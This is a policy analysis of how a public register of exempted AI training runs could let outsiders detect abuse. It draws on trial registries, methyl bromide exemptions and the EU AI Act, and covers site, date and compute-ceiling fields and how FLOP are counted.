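Medical researchers register their trials to stop people from changing their account of a project once they know how it turned out, and that reason applies to exempted runs too. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the researchers can decide afterwards which outcome matters most, they can present a failed trial as a success by picking whichever one improved by chance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have asked researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient.

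The World Health Organization's minimum data set for registering clinical trials has 24 items. Many are administrative, such as the sponsor, funding sources and contact details. Others are commitments that readers can check later, such as the target number of patients, the date of first enrolment and the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial is designed to measure. Researchers should name the outcome and specify how and when they will measure it. The data set also includes the registration date, so readers can tell whether a commitment preceded the results.

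Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trials published in 2008 in three fields of medicine. They could properly compare the registered and published primary outcomes for only 147 (46%). Most of the others were unregistered or registered only after the trial ended, and 39 were registered with a blank or unclear primary outcome. Among the 147, the registered and published outcomes differed in 46 (31%). The reviewers could judge the effect of the change in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Innocent changes should have weakened the findings about as often as they strengthened them.

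The COMPare project, run by Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford, made the same comparison as trials were published. Over six weeks in 2015, the team checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals against their registry entries or earlier protocols. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about 58 trials that needed correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some editors disputed that the discrepancies mattered.

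Both studies show only that researchers departed from their entries, not whether registration changes behaviour. The best-known evidence on that question comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after the main American registry had opened. All 25 later trials had named their primary outcome in advance. Twelve of them reported a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease, which researchers without a registered commitment might have presented as the main finding.

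The fall from 57% to 8% compares two periods, and standard care for heart disease improved over the same decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit. The study supports the view that registration restrained researchers, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall registration caused.

A register of AI runs could use the same method by asking developers to name, before training starts, the compute ceiling, the end date and the evaluations they will run. But the studies of trials could compare entries with journal papers only because the researchers wanted to publish. Mathieu and colleagues could not have caught a sponsor who published nothing about a trial, and a developer that kept its model for internal use would likewise leave nothing to compare with its entry. AI developers also have more legitimate reasons to change plans halfway, since they adjust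 training in response to what they see. An honest developer would therefore produce more mismatches than an honest medical researcher, unless the entry allowed dated and explained amendments.

### Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers used the gas methyl bromide to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to end its ordinary production and import by 2005. Governments could ask for exemptions for critical uses that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Countries could produce or import new gas for these uses only if existing stocks were too small or of too poor quality.

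To get an exemption, a government nominated a number of tonnes each year for each crop or use. A committee of technical experts reviewed the nominations, and the parties to the protocol approved an amount. Governments then reported how much they had produced, imported, used and held in stock. The parties could therefore compare four numbers, all in tonnes, without judging farmers' intentions.

The stocks caused the greatest controversy. The United States nominated roughly 10,000 tonnes for 2005, and the parties approved about 9,550, more than a third of what the country had used in 1991. American companies already held about 13,000 tonnes that they had made or imported before the ban, in principle enough to cover every approved use for more than a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency at first treated the size of this stock as confidential business information, so outsiders could not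 compare the figures until it released the total.

The figure does not prove that the exemptions were an abuse. Private companies owned the stock, some of it was in the wrong place or already promised to customers, and American rules allowed them to sell it for uses beyond the approved list. But a reader who knew only the nominated and approved amounts would have seen a modest and careful reduction, while one who also knew about the stock could have asked why the country needed to make more gas at all. The exemptions later shrank anyway, and for 2016 the parties approved fewer than 250 tonnes for the United States.

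For an AI register, the nearest equivalent of the methyl bromide stock is a site's spare capacity, meaning the computation it could perform during the registered period beyond the run's ceiling. Methyl bromide is used up when a farmer puts it in the soil, but a chip that has finished an exempted run can then start an illegal one, so the register would have to describe spare capacity over a period rather than as a quantity in store. Methyl bromide also came from a few producers and passed through customs, which gave governments several independent records of the same tonnes. Chip sales leave similar records, but there are no such records of how many operations a chip performs after delivery.

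### Self-declared exemptions under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess students. A provider may decide that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. The original Act requires the provider to document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database before selling it.

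Section B of Annex VIII lists the information for such an entry:

- the name and contact details of the provider, of anyone submitting the entry on its behalf and of any authorised representative;
- the system's trade name and any other reference that identifies it;
- a description of its intended purpose;
- the condition in the Act that makes it exempt, with a short summary of the provider's grounds;
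- whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
- the member states where it is available.

This is the only one of the five registers designed for exemptions that providers grant themselves. It has no quantitative fields and no target that a provider could miss. An outsider could compare a system's stated purpose with its advertising or with how customers use it, and would notice if a provider described the system as a clerical aid but sold it as a way to reject applicants. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't read.

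In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delete the duty to register exempt systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the AI rules. It considered the entries a disproportionate burden because providers would still have to document their reasoning and show it to regulators on request. National governments and the European Parliament wanted to keep the duty, and did so in their 2026 compromise. Without the entries, a regulator who already suspected a provider could still ask for its documents, but competitors, journalists and rejected applicants would not know that the provider had claimed an exemption.

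It is too early for anyone to have measured how often providers misuse the exemption. The comparison with training runs also fails on one point, which is that outsiders can see less of a training run. The Act covers products in use, which a customer or test buyer can try, whereas an exempted training run happens before there is a product and may never lead to one on the market.

### Numbers fixed in advance and free-text purposes

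In these cases, the fields that best exposed abuse were numbers or specific commitments that the registrant fixed before the event and that others could later compare with a second figure. This is an inference from a handful of registers, not a published finding. The second figure was always as important as the first. Without catch figures, 850 whales a year would have looked like an ambitious research plan, and without stock figures, 9,550 tonnes would have looked like a necessary transition. If a register published a developer's ceiling before a run but no total afterwards, readers could not compare the two.

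Free-text purposes rarely exposed abuse on their own. A phrase such as "practical applications" fits a weather satellite and a spy satellite equally well, so it is almost useless for verification. An AI register should still include purposes, because they can help reviewers judge whether a number is justified. The judges in the whaling case needed Japan's stated objectives to find that its sample sizes were unreasonable. Similarly, if the hospital group from the earlier example had to explain why reading medical scans required 3 × 10^24 FLOP, specialists could compare its explanation with the size of existing medical models. They would have no explanation to check if the entry said only "medical research".

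Even specific fields failed when the register did not fix their timing. The United States reported orbits as of a convenient moment, many researchers registered trials after the trials had ended, and JARPA II had no end date at which anyone could say it had fallen short. Dating every entry and every later change would not compromise the developer's secrecy, and would have closed the first two gaps.

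A registrant can also avoid a mismatch by setting itself a generous limit. Nobody exceeded the whaling permits, perhaps partly because Japan had set its own limits high enough. An AI developer expecting outsiders to look for overruns could request a ceiling three times larger than it needed, then train a second model within it. Publishing the final total as well would expose a habit of asking for too much over several runs, but only if the reported total were true. In the whaling and satellite cases, others could do their own count.

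Exposing abuse also took someone with the time and motive to make the comparison. Australia opposed whaling and could take Japan to court, and the satellite study drew on decades of cataloguing. The COMPare team read every paper in five journals for six weeks, but editors printed fewer than half of its letters. A register of exempted runs would be much smaller than any list of satellites or trials, perhaps a few dozen entries a year, so one university or campaign group could check them all.

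The five registers can't show how many abuses went unnoticed, because the known cases are only those that a comparison exposed. The 31% that Mathieu and colleagues found excludes trials that their sponsors never published, and the 17 probable deliberate omissions exclude secret satellites that neither trackers nor astronomers identified. Both figures are best read as minimums for their registers, and neither estimates how much abuse a register of AI runs would miss.

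## What do the developer, the site and the dates let outsiders check?

The developer, the site and the dates identify who is responsible for a run, where to look for it and when it should stop, but they don't describe its computation. Few of these fields can expose an abuse alone, but without them outsiders would have nothing to compare the rest of the entry with. Nobody appears to have assessed these fields for a moratorium, so most judgements about what each one proves, or what sensitive information it reveals, are inferences from work written for other purposes.

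### A permanent run number

The body that grants an exemption could give each run a permanent number. Outsiders could use the number to link evidence about a run, though they couldn't check the number itself against anything physical. For example, an engineer could cite run 15 in a complaint, the developer could print the number in the finished model's documentation, and a later entry could name run 15's model as its parent.

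Numbering runs in sequence lets outsiders check for missing entries. If runs 14 and 16 are public and run 15 is not, someone has withheld or removed an entry. The granting body could also number the applications and list each refused one as a number marked "refused", with no company name. Readers would then know how often the body refuses, which they need to judge a complaint of favouritism, but not whether the favoured company's competitors were among those refused. Rivals would learn only how many applications there had been. A body determined to hide an exemption could avoid leaving a gap by never giving that exemption a number.

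### The developer and its controlling owner

Outsiders can compare a developer's name with company registers, published accounts, scientific papers and job advertisements. The name mainly helps them notice favouritism, but a developer can easily hide repeat exemptions by applying through subsidiaries. Suppose the hospital group set up three subsidiaries and each obtained its own exemption with a ceiling of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Readers would count three unrelated projects unless the register also named the controlling owner. With that name, they could see that one applicant held all three exemptions and ask whether the runs were stages of a single model.

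A bill in the US Congress would create a public list of developers, with a related rule on owners. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model counts as large if, together with its affiliates, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without first filing a statement with the Commerce Department. The statement would contain:

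- the developer's name and every other name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main place of business and its US offices;
- its owners, meaning everyone with at least 5% of a privately held company now or in the past five years, but only those with at least 50% of a publicly traded one;
- three points of contact.

Developers would renew the statement every year, or sooner if the details changed or a frontier model changed hands. The department would publish a list of the large developers that had filed, without their contact details. The bill does not make clear whether the list would include the owners. It excludes only the contact details, so the rest of the statement might be public, but a "list of large frontier developers" could also mean only their names. Either way, the statement has no field for sites, training runs or dates. The public would learn which companies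 train very large models, which is mostly known already. The hospital group would not have to file, because its run is only 3% of the bill's threshold.

The bill's two ownership thresholds would not suit an international register. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to the newsletter techtrenches.dev. Had the bill been in force, the company would have had to name its 5% owners before that date, and afterwards only an owner with half the company, if there was one. This may be reasonable in the United States, where securities law already makes large shareholders of listed companies identify themselves, but a register with developers from many countries could not rely on that. It would also need to record who controls the votes, since a founder can control a company while owning a small part of it. Naming the controlling owner would reveal almost nothing about a listed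 company and more about a private one, but nothing about how the private company trains its models.

As of early December 2026 the bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. She published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text was not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress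 ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The site operator, the responsible state and the granting body

Developers often rent chips from another company, sometimes in another country. Belfield thinks the ownership of a cluster matters because it shows which company is accountable and best placed to answer further questions. Naming the owner also lets its staff and suppliers know which entry to compare with their own observations.

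If a developer with an exemption rented chips in a data centre abroad, an entry with only its name and home country would point outsiders to the wrong place. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Publishing the data centre operator's name would reveal a supplier relationship, and Belfield notes that rivals could use details of a cluster and its owner to estimate a company's costs. But cloud companies often announce their large AI customers anyway, so for many runs the entry would reveal little extra.

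When the developer, the operator and the site are in different countries, an outsider also needs to know which government is responsible for the run. The entry should therefore name one responsible state. Without a rule that makes one state responsible, each government can leave the entry to another, as some did with satellites. Under the MIRI draft, a government would then know where to send its formal inquiry.

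The field naming the granting body would be more useful if it also gave the date of the decision and the governments that could have vetoed it, since the name alone would not help anyone check a run if one body granted every exemption. Readers could then count how often the United States let a Chinese company's exemption through, and how often China did the same for an American company. A long record without a veto on either side would not prove an exchange of favours, because the applications might all have been sound, but outsiders could compare them with applications from other countries' developers. These fields contain no technical information, so publishing them could at worst reveal an embarrassing diplomatic pattern.

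### Estimating a data centre's size from outside

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands beside the building or on its roof. An analyst can therefore estimate a data centre's size without going inside. The steps are roughly these:

1. Find the site through news reports, planning applications or company announcements, and buy recent high-resolution satellite images.
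2. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans.
3. Work out how much heat equipment of that type and size can remove, which is close to the most electricity the building can use.
4. Compare the result with power permits, grid connections and the company's own statements.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of the largest AI data centres, uses images to estimate a site's cooling capacity. It says the true capacity can be as much as twice its estimate or as little as half, partly because an image doesn't show how fast the fans turn. If an estimate from cooling alone is 100 megawatts (MW), the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 200 MW.

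Permits can narrow the range. American regulators often require an air-quality permit for backup generators or gas turbines, and the permit lists their number and size. But a permit shows what an operator may install, which can be far more than it uses. Operators also buy spare generators and cooling units in case of failure. Many countries do not publish such permits, so the method works best where the authorities are already fairly open.

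An error of this size matters a lot for small runs. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 2,000 chips that could complete the hospital group's run in about five weeks would use roughly 3 MW. At a site that an analyst put at 100 MW, an undeclared run ten times larger would still fall well within the error. Outsiders could therefore use the estimate to find only large mismatches, such as an entry that describes a small facility where images show a huge campus. If the named building had too little cooling for the registered run, that would suggest the developer was training somewhere else. The computation a site of a given size could perform also depends on its chips and the length of the registered period.

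Images can also show whether a site is busy. Cooling towers give off plumes in cold weather, turbines produce exhaust, and infrared sensors can pick up warm roofs. But images can't show which workload is running, because a data centre gives off the same heat whether its chips are training an exempted model, training a forbidden one or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could reliably classify chips' work even from measurements such as power use if a government was trying to deceive them, although temporary access to the code might make it feasible. A satellite provides much less information than a power meter.

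An inactive site is better evidence about an entry's accuracy than an active one. If the only building at the site is cold when the registered run should be in progress, the entry has the wrong place or date. A warm building has many possible explanations, most of them innocent.

### Municipality or exact buildings

Belfield doubts that the location of a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) training cluster can stay secret, because its size reveals its purpose. He adds that outsiders can often identify its energy source from satellite images, which show gas turbines on the site or a line to a nearby power station. McKernon and colleagues raised the opposing concern about saboteurs and thieves.

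Belfield's argument is persuasive for the sites he has in mind, although an operator could divide even a gigawatt site between training and other work. It applies much less to exempted runs. A gigawatt of H100s working at half speed would complete the hospital group's run in under two and a half hours, if the developer could spread the work over all the chips. An analyst with one image a day would probably miss it. A 3 MW cluster could occupy part of one floor in an ordinary data centre that nobody had noticed. In both cases, even outsiders who knew the building might not know that an exempted run was taking place there, so the entry would give an attacker new information.

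An attacker who wants to cut a power line or start a fire needs the site's address, and would find the dates useful as well. An attacker who wants to steal the model over a network needs to know the developer and the operator more than the address. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make theft by hackers harder. Hiding the address would do little to prevent such theft, so the case for publishing only an approximate location rests mainly on the risk of physical sabotage.

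| Published location | What outsiders could check | What it would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Exact buildings | Size and activity in images; permits for that address; whether two runs share a building | A precise target, and the period when damage would be most costly |
| Municipality | Whether a suitable data centre exists there; local permits and news | Little in a city with many data centres; the exact building in a town with only one |
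| Municipality and a permanent site code | As for the municipality, and also whether two runs share a building | How often one site hosts exempted runs |

Requiring entries to name the municipality would protect some developers and expose others, and the best-protected developers would also be the hardest to check. Frankfurt has dozens of data centres, so neither a saboteur nor a satellite analyst could tell from the city's name alone which one was meant. In a small town with a single large data centre, naming the town would identify the building.

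A site code would restore part of what is lost. Under the MIRI draft, governments would already give the technical body the exact locations of their clusters. The technical body could publish a code for each site in the register and keep the coordinates to itself. If three developers had runs at site 7, readers would know the runs shared a building, and an employee could tell a journalist that site 7 was her workplace.

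The register could also publish the exact building addresses after the run ends. Analysts could then check satellite companies' archived images from the registered dates, and a saboteur would no longer have a run to disrupt. The late release would not help anyone stop an abuse in progress, and a developer might object that it planned to use the building again, though by then the address would be one of many past sites.

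Some governments would want to withhold even the municipality, particularly for military sites. A register could borrow the FRONTIER Act's rule for published reports, which lets a developer redact text to protect security or trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify the redaction in the publication, keep the withheld information for five years, and give the Commerce Department a full copy. Stating a reason for each withheld location is better than just leaving it blank, because readers can then count how often each government gives that reason.

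### When one run uses several sites

Listing a single location is misleading if the developer trains one model at several data centres. Scher and Thiergart expected advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They also expected governments evading a ban to favour this approach, using clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips that would each attract little attention.

Suppose the hospital group's entry listed one site with 2,000 H100s, and the group secretly connected a second site with 5,000. In the same five weeks, the second site could add up to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the ceiling for the whole run. An outsider comparing satellite images of the listed site with the entry would find nothing wrong. Only someone at the second site, or an inspector, would be able to notice.

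An entry would therefore need to list every site in the run, with its operator, state, location and dates, and declare that the list is complete. With that declaration, a technician who found her cluster working on the model at an unlisted site could tell that the entry was wrong. If the register named only a main site, she would have no reason to think so. Publishing all the sites would show rivals how the developer divides its work, which reveals something about its engineering. The site codes would limit what rivals learn without hiding the number of sites.

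Scher and Thiergart suggest two measures that could support these fields with evidence from the chips. Servers around the world could verify roughly where new chips are by timing their replies to signals, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. This might reveal only a chip's general area, so a published confirmation need not expose the building. However, an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position. Inspectors could also restrict how much data flows in and out of a group of chips, leaving enough capacity to serve users but too little to train efficiently with chips elsewhere. The register could then state that inspectors had confirmed the restriction.

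The first idea has a commercial counterpart. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia announced in November that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to verify the location of its chips, as part of its response to the scandal over sales to China. This would help confirm that the chips are at the declared site, but it would not show that the training run is taking place there.

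### Start and expiry dates

Outsiders can do little with a training date that only the company has seen, as Anthropic's postponed run shows. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the start of pre-training from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted stronger security for the model's weights (its parameters) and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. He described the delay as a precaution and said it did not follow from any security or safety incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone the run further if necessary.

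Anthropic also described demanding steps that fit this explanation. According to Mathur, it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It said it had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

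techtrenches.dev objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and nobody outside would see the day training began. Anthropic was the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone would decide when its preparations were good enough. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the relevant paragraph of the essay, and a commenter asked whether the company might simply have finished pre-training other models and be using its chips for post-training. The data centres would be busy in either case. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a pause that was only a cover.

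Some evidence for the delay comes from outside the essay. According to the newsletter, Anthropic had already told investors about a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October. The newsletter's author accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They might be able to confirm a start date. However, according to the newsletter, the evaluation group METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so its visit ended before the run was due to begin.

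Anthropic was free to start whenever it liked, so this was not an exempted run and the company broke no rule. But if a register entry had contained the November date before the announcement, anyone could have seen the date change and read the reason. The register would not have shown whether training began in January. It also would not stop a developer from registering an unrealistically early date to win credit for postponing it. Under a moratorium, a late start would be harmless. The abuses to look for are training before the exemption takes effect and training after it expires.

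The commenter's question about post-training also shows that a register would need to define its dates, because developers test their code with small trial runs before the main one and may adjust the model for months afterwards. The start could be the first training step that counts towards the compute ceiling, and the end could be the last such step, including post-training. A clear end date would also make other promises easier to check. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The newsletter points out that the essay does not mention anyone checking this, and outsiders could not count the 14 days without a published end date.

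The dates let outsiders check more when the registered period is short. If the hospital group needed five weeks and its exemption lasted a year, it could train a second model in the remaining 47 weeks and stay within its registered dates. An eight-week period would allow for breakdowns but leave much less time for a second model. The entry should also list the permitted period, fixed in advance, separately from the actual start and end dates, which the developer would add within a few days of each event.

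Employees can make better use of these dates than satellite analysts. As an invented example, suppose an engineer would see training outside the registered dates in 80% of abuses, and would mistake something innocent for it in 1% of honest runs. The likelihood ratio is 80, so one such observation would raise the probability of abuse from 2% to about 62%. An analyst looking at a shared data centre might see activity outside the dates in 98% of abuses and 95% of honest runs, because other customers also use the building. That ratio is barely above 1, so the probability would stay at about 2%.

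The dates may also be the most commercially sensitive of these fields. Belfield notes that competitors could change their plans to release a model first, and that competition authorities sometimes treat release dates as sensitive. He adds that publishing such information should not raise the antitrust concerns that sharing it privately among a few competitors would. Disclosure would matter less during a moratorium, since most rivals could not start a large training run in response. Anthropic's willingness to announce the months of its own delay also suggests that companies can tolerate publishing dates to the nearest month, though a company may volunteer only information that makes it look good.

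Month-level dates would be too vague for a five-week run, because a 30-day error could hide nearly all of a second run. Exact dates are more useful, and most of their risk comes from publishing them in advance. The register could publish the exact expiry date from the beginning and the actual start date only once training was under way. Saboteurs would then have less warning, and employees could still tell when the run should be over.

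### Renewals

A renewal should appear as a new dated line under the same run number, with the reason for the extension and the name of the body that approved it. The old expiry date should stay visible. Readers could then compare the reason with later events. If a developer blamed a chip shortage for two successive extensions while satellite images showed its site growing, readers would have reason to question that explanation.

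Rivals and investors can infer from an extension that a run is behind schedule, and a detailed reason may show them why. A short list of standard reasons, such as hardware failure, a safety pause or a change of plan, would reveal less than free text and make developers easier to compare. It would also be easier to abuse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a reported hardware failure was real. The number and total length of extensions can't be disguised in the same way, so they are more useful to outsiders than the reasons.

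Penalties for false entries would need to be much larger than those in the FRONTIER Act, which would fine a developer $10,000 a day for false information in its statement. Over a five-week run, the fines would total $350,000, less than the cost of a cluster of 16 H100s.

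## What should the register say about computing power?

Once an entry names a site and a registered period, an outsider can estimate how much computation the run could have used, because a given number of chips can perform only so many operations in a month. To judge that estimate, the outsider also needs to know how much computation the exemption permitted. A useful entry would therefore give the compute ceiling, the amount the developer used, and the capacity installed at the site. The recommendations below on how to publish these figures are inferences from existing counting rules and arithmetic, not published findings.

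### The ceiling, the amount used and the installed capacity

The compute ceiling and the compute used are quantities, measured in FLOP, while installed capacity is a speed, measured in FLOP per second or H100-equivalents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP for the quantity and FLOPS for the speed. A register should spell out the units, because the one-letter difference is easy to miss.

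| Figure | What outsiders can compare it with | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The stated purpose; the site's capacity over the registered period; the amount used; the developer's other ceilings | The largest run the developer might attempt |
| Amount used | The ceiling; the size of the finished model, if public; what engineers saw | The approximate cost of the run and, for a model of known size, how much data it took |
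| Installed capacity | Satellite images, permits and company statements; the ceiling | How quickly the developer could train something else |

Publishing the ceiling on computing power gives outsiders the most useful information while revealing the least to rivals. The granting body sets the ceiling before training, so later figures can show that a run exceeded it. Rivals learn only a maximum, which may be well above what the developer plans to use.

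The amount used has the opposite problem, because the developer supplies it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that training compute is useful partly because a developer can estimate it before a run and it can be verified afterwards. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computation among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. But this verification requires access to chips or records, which a journalist does not have. A developer that exceeded its ceiling would report a total just below it, so for most outsiders the likelihood ratio of a compliant total is close to 1. For an engineer who can see the job records, a false total would be strong evidence of abuse.

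Installed capacity is already partly public. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* describes a memo, obtained by Bloomberg, in which OpenAI boasted of plans for 30 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and Anthropic had 1.4. Companies that advertise their total capacity to investors can hardly call it a secret. The capacity of one site, or of the part a developer rents, is more sensitive, particularly for small clusters.

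### What counts towards the total

A compute ceiling is of little use unless every developer counts the same things. The most developed official rules come from the EU. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language, or produce images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes further duties on its provider. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their annex gives two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture.

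The AI Act's explanation of the 10^25 threshold covers all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A register could adopt that principle, but each part of it raises a difficulty.

Pre-training is the easiest part to count. As the European Commission notes, training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. For a typical language model, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Processing the token takes two of them, and working out the adjustments to the parameters takes four. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and that the company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

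6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An outsider could repeat this calculation for any model whose developer publishes its size and the amount of data. An exact total leaks information because a rival who knows the model's size can use the same formula to find the amount of data.

Computing power is harder to count for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. The register should count the computation used for both the attempts and the adjustments. While the model is making its attempts, the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer customers' questions. A rule that counted only the adjustments would therefore omit much of the computation, and a developer could describe the omitted part as ordinary use of a finished model.

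The count of computing power should include synthetic data that a developer generates and then discards. Synthetic data is text or other material that an existing model produces for training. Suppose a developer has a model write ten drafts of each passage and keeps the best. Writing them takes about 10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, while training a model of the same size on that token takes six. Counting only the kept drafts would leave out 18 of the 26 operations.

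If a developer buys training data generated by a model, another company did the computation that produced it. A small model can acquire much of a larger model's ability by training on its output, a technique called distillation. A developer could therefore stay far below the exemption's computing ceiling and still finish with a much stronger model than its reported total suggests. For this reason, the register entry should name any model that produced a substantial part of the training data.

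The AI Act's explanation does not mention failed attempts, and companies often leave them out. DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and experiments from its estimate of V3's cost. If the register allowed this, a developer could train a second model and call it a failure. It would be safer to count every attempt under the exemption, failed or not, and set the ceiling high enough to allow for some failures. A developer who expected to need 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP might get a ceiling of 3 × 10^24. Small preliminary experiments are too numerous to list, but the developer could report their total FLOP.

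### How much a site could compute in a month

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

computation = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and some break down. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, those hours would have yielded 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10^24, so utilisation was about 35%.

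Now consider a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents and an exemption with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP:

1. The chips' combined rated speed is 20,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
2. At 35% utilisation, they achieve about 6.9 × 10^18.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they perform about 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP a day.
4. They reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 days and 1.8 × 10^25 after 30.

If the exemption lasts 30 days and the developer has no other chips, the run can use at most about 1.8 times its computing ceiling. An outsider could calculate that limit without access to the site, provided that the reported number of chips is correct. To exceed the ceiling tenfold, a developer would have to keep training after the expiry date or add chips, and employees could notice either.

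The limit depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. At half the rated speed, which the earlier estimates for the hospital group assumed, it rises to 2.6 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in an 8-bit format when they estimate training costs. An H100 is twice as fast in that format as in 16-bit, so their assumption would give 5.1 times the ceiling. The register would need to specify the format as well as the unit.

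| Chips at the site | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 35% | 30-day total at 35%, as a multiple of the ceiling | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 200,000 | 1.7 | 18 | 26 | 51 |

With 200,000 chips, the developer could complete the exempted run in about 40 hours, leaving 28 days for anything else. The site could perform 18 times the computation allowed within the registered period, so an outsider could no longer use the dates and number of chips to tell whether the run exceeded the ceiling.

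### Spare capacity

In the 30-day example, the site with 20,000 chips has 8 × 10^24 FLOP of spare capacity beyond the ceiling, less than the run itself. The site with 200,000 chips has about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 17 more runs of the same size. An honest developer would have as much spare capacity as a dishonest one at the same site, so spare capacity isn't evidence of cheating, and the public can't use the check to tell the two apart.

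Inspectors could get round the problem by checking the data centre's records of its chips' work, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The last step is to show that too few chip-hours remain unverified to have allowed a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe this step as non-trivial for most ways of classifying the work.

The step is demanding at a large site. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days, which leaves 6.4 million for other work. To rule out a second run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, inspectors would have to account for about 87% of that work. A site with 200,000 chips has 144 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the other work, so an error of even 1% would be enough to hide a forbidden run.

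The terms of the exemption could limit spare capacity. Cutting the registered period at the larger site to three days would bring the limit back to 1.8 times the ceiling, but a single serious breakdown would force an honest developer to ask for an extension. Confining the run to 20,000 of the 200,000 chips would achieve the same limit and keep the 30-day period. The entry would then give the number of chips assigned to the run and state whether inspectors had restricted those chips' connections to the rest of the site. However, the other 180,000 chips could still be used to train a forbidden model without affecting the exempted run, and a public entry for a single run does not cover them.

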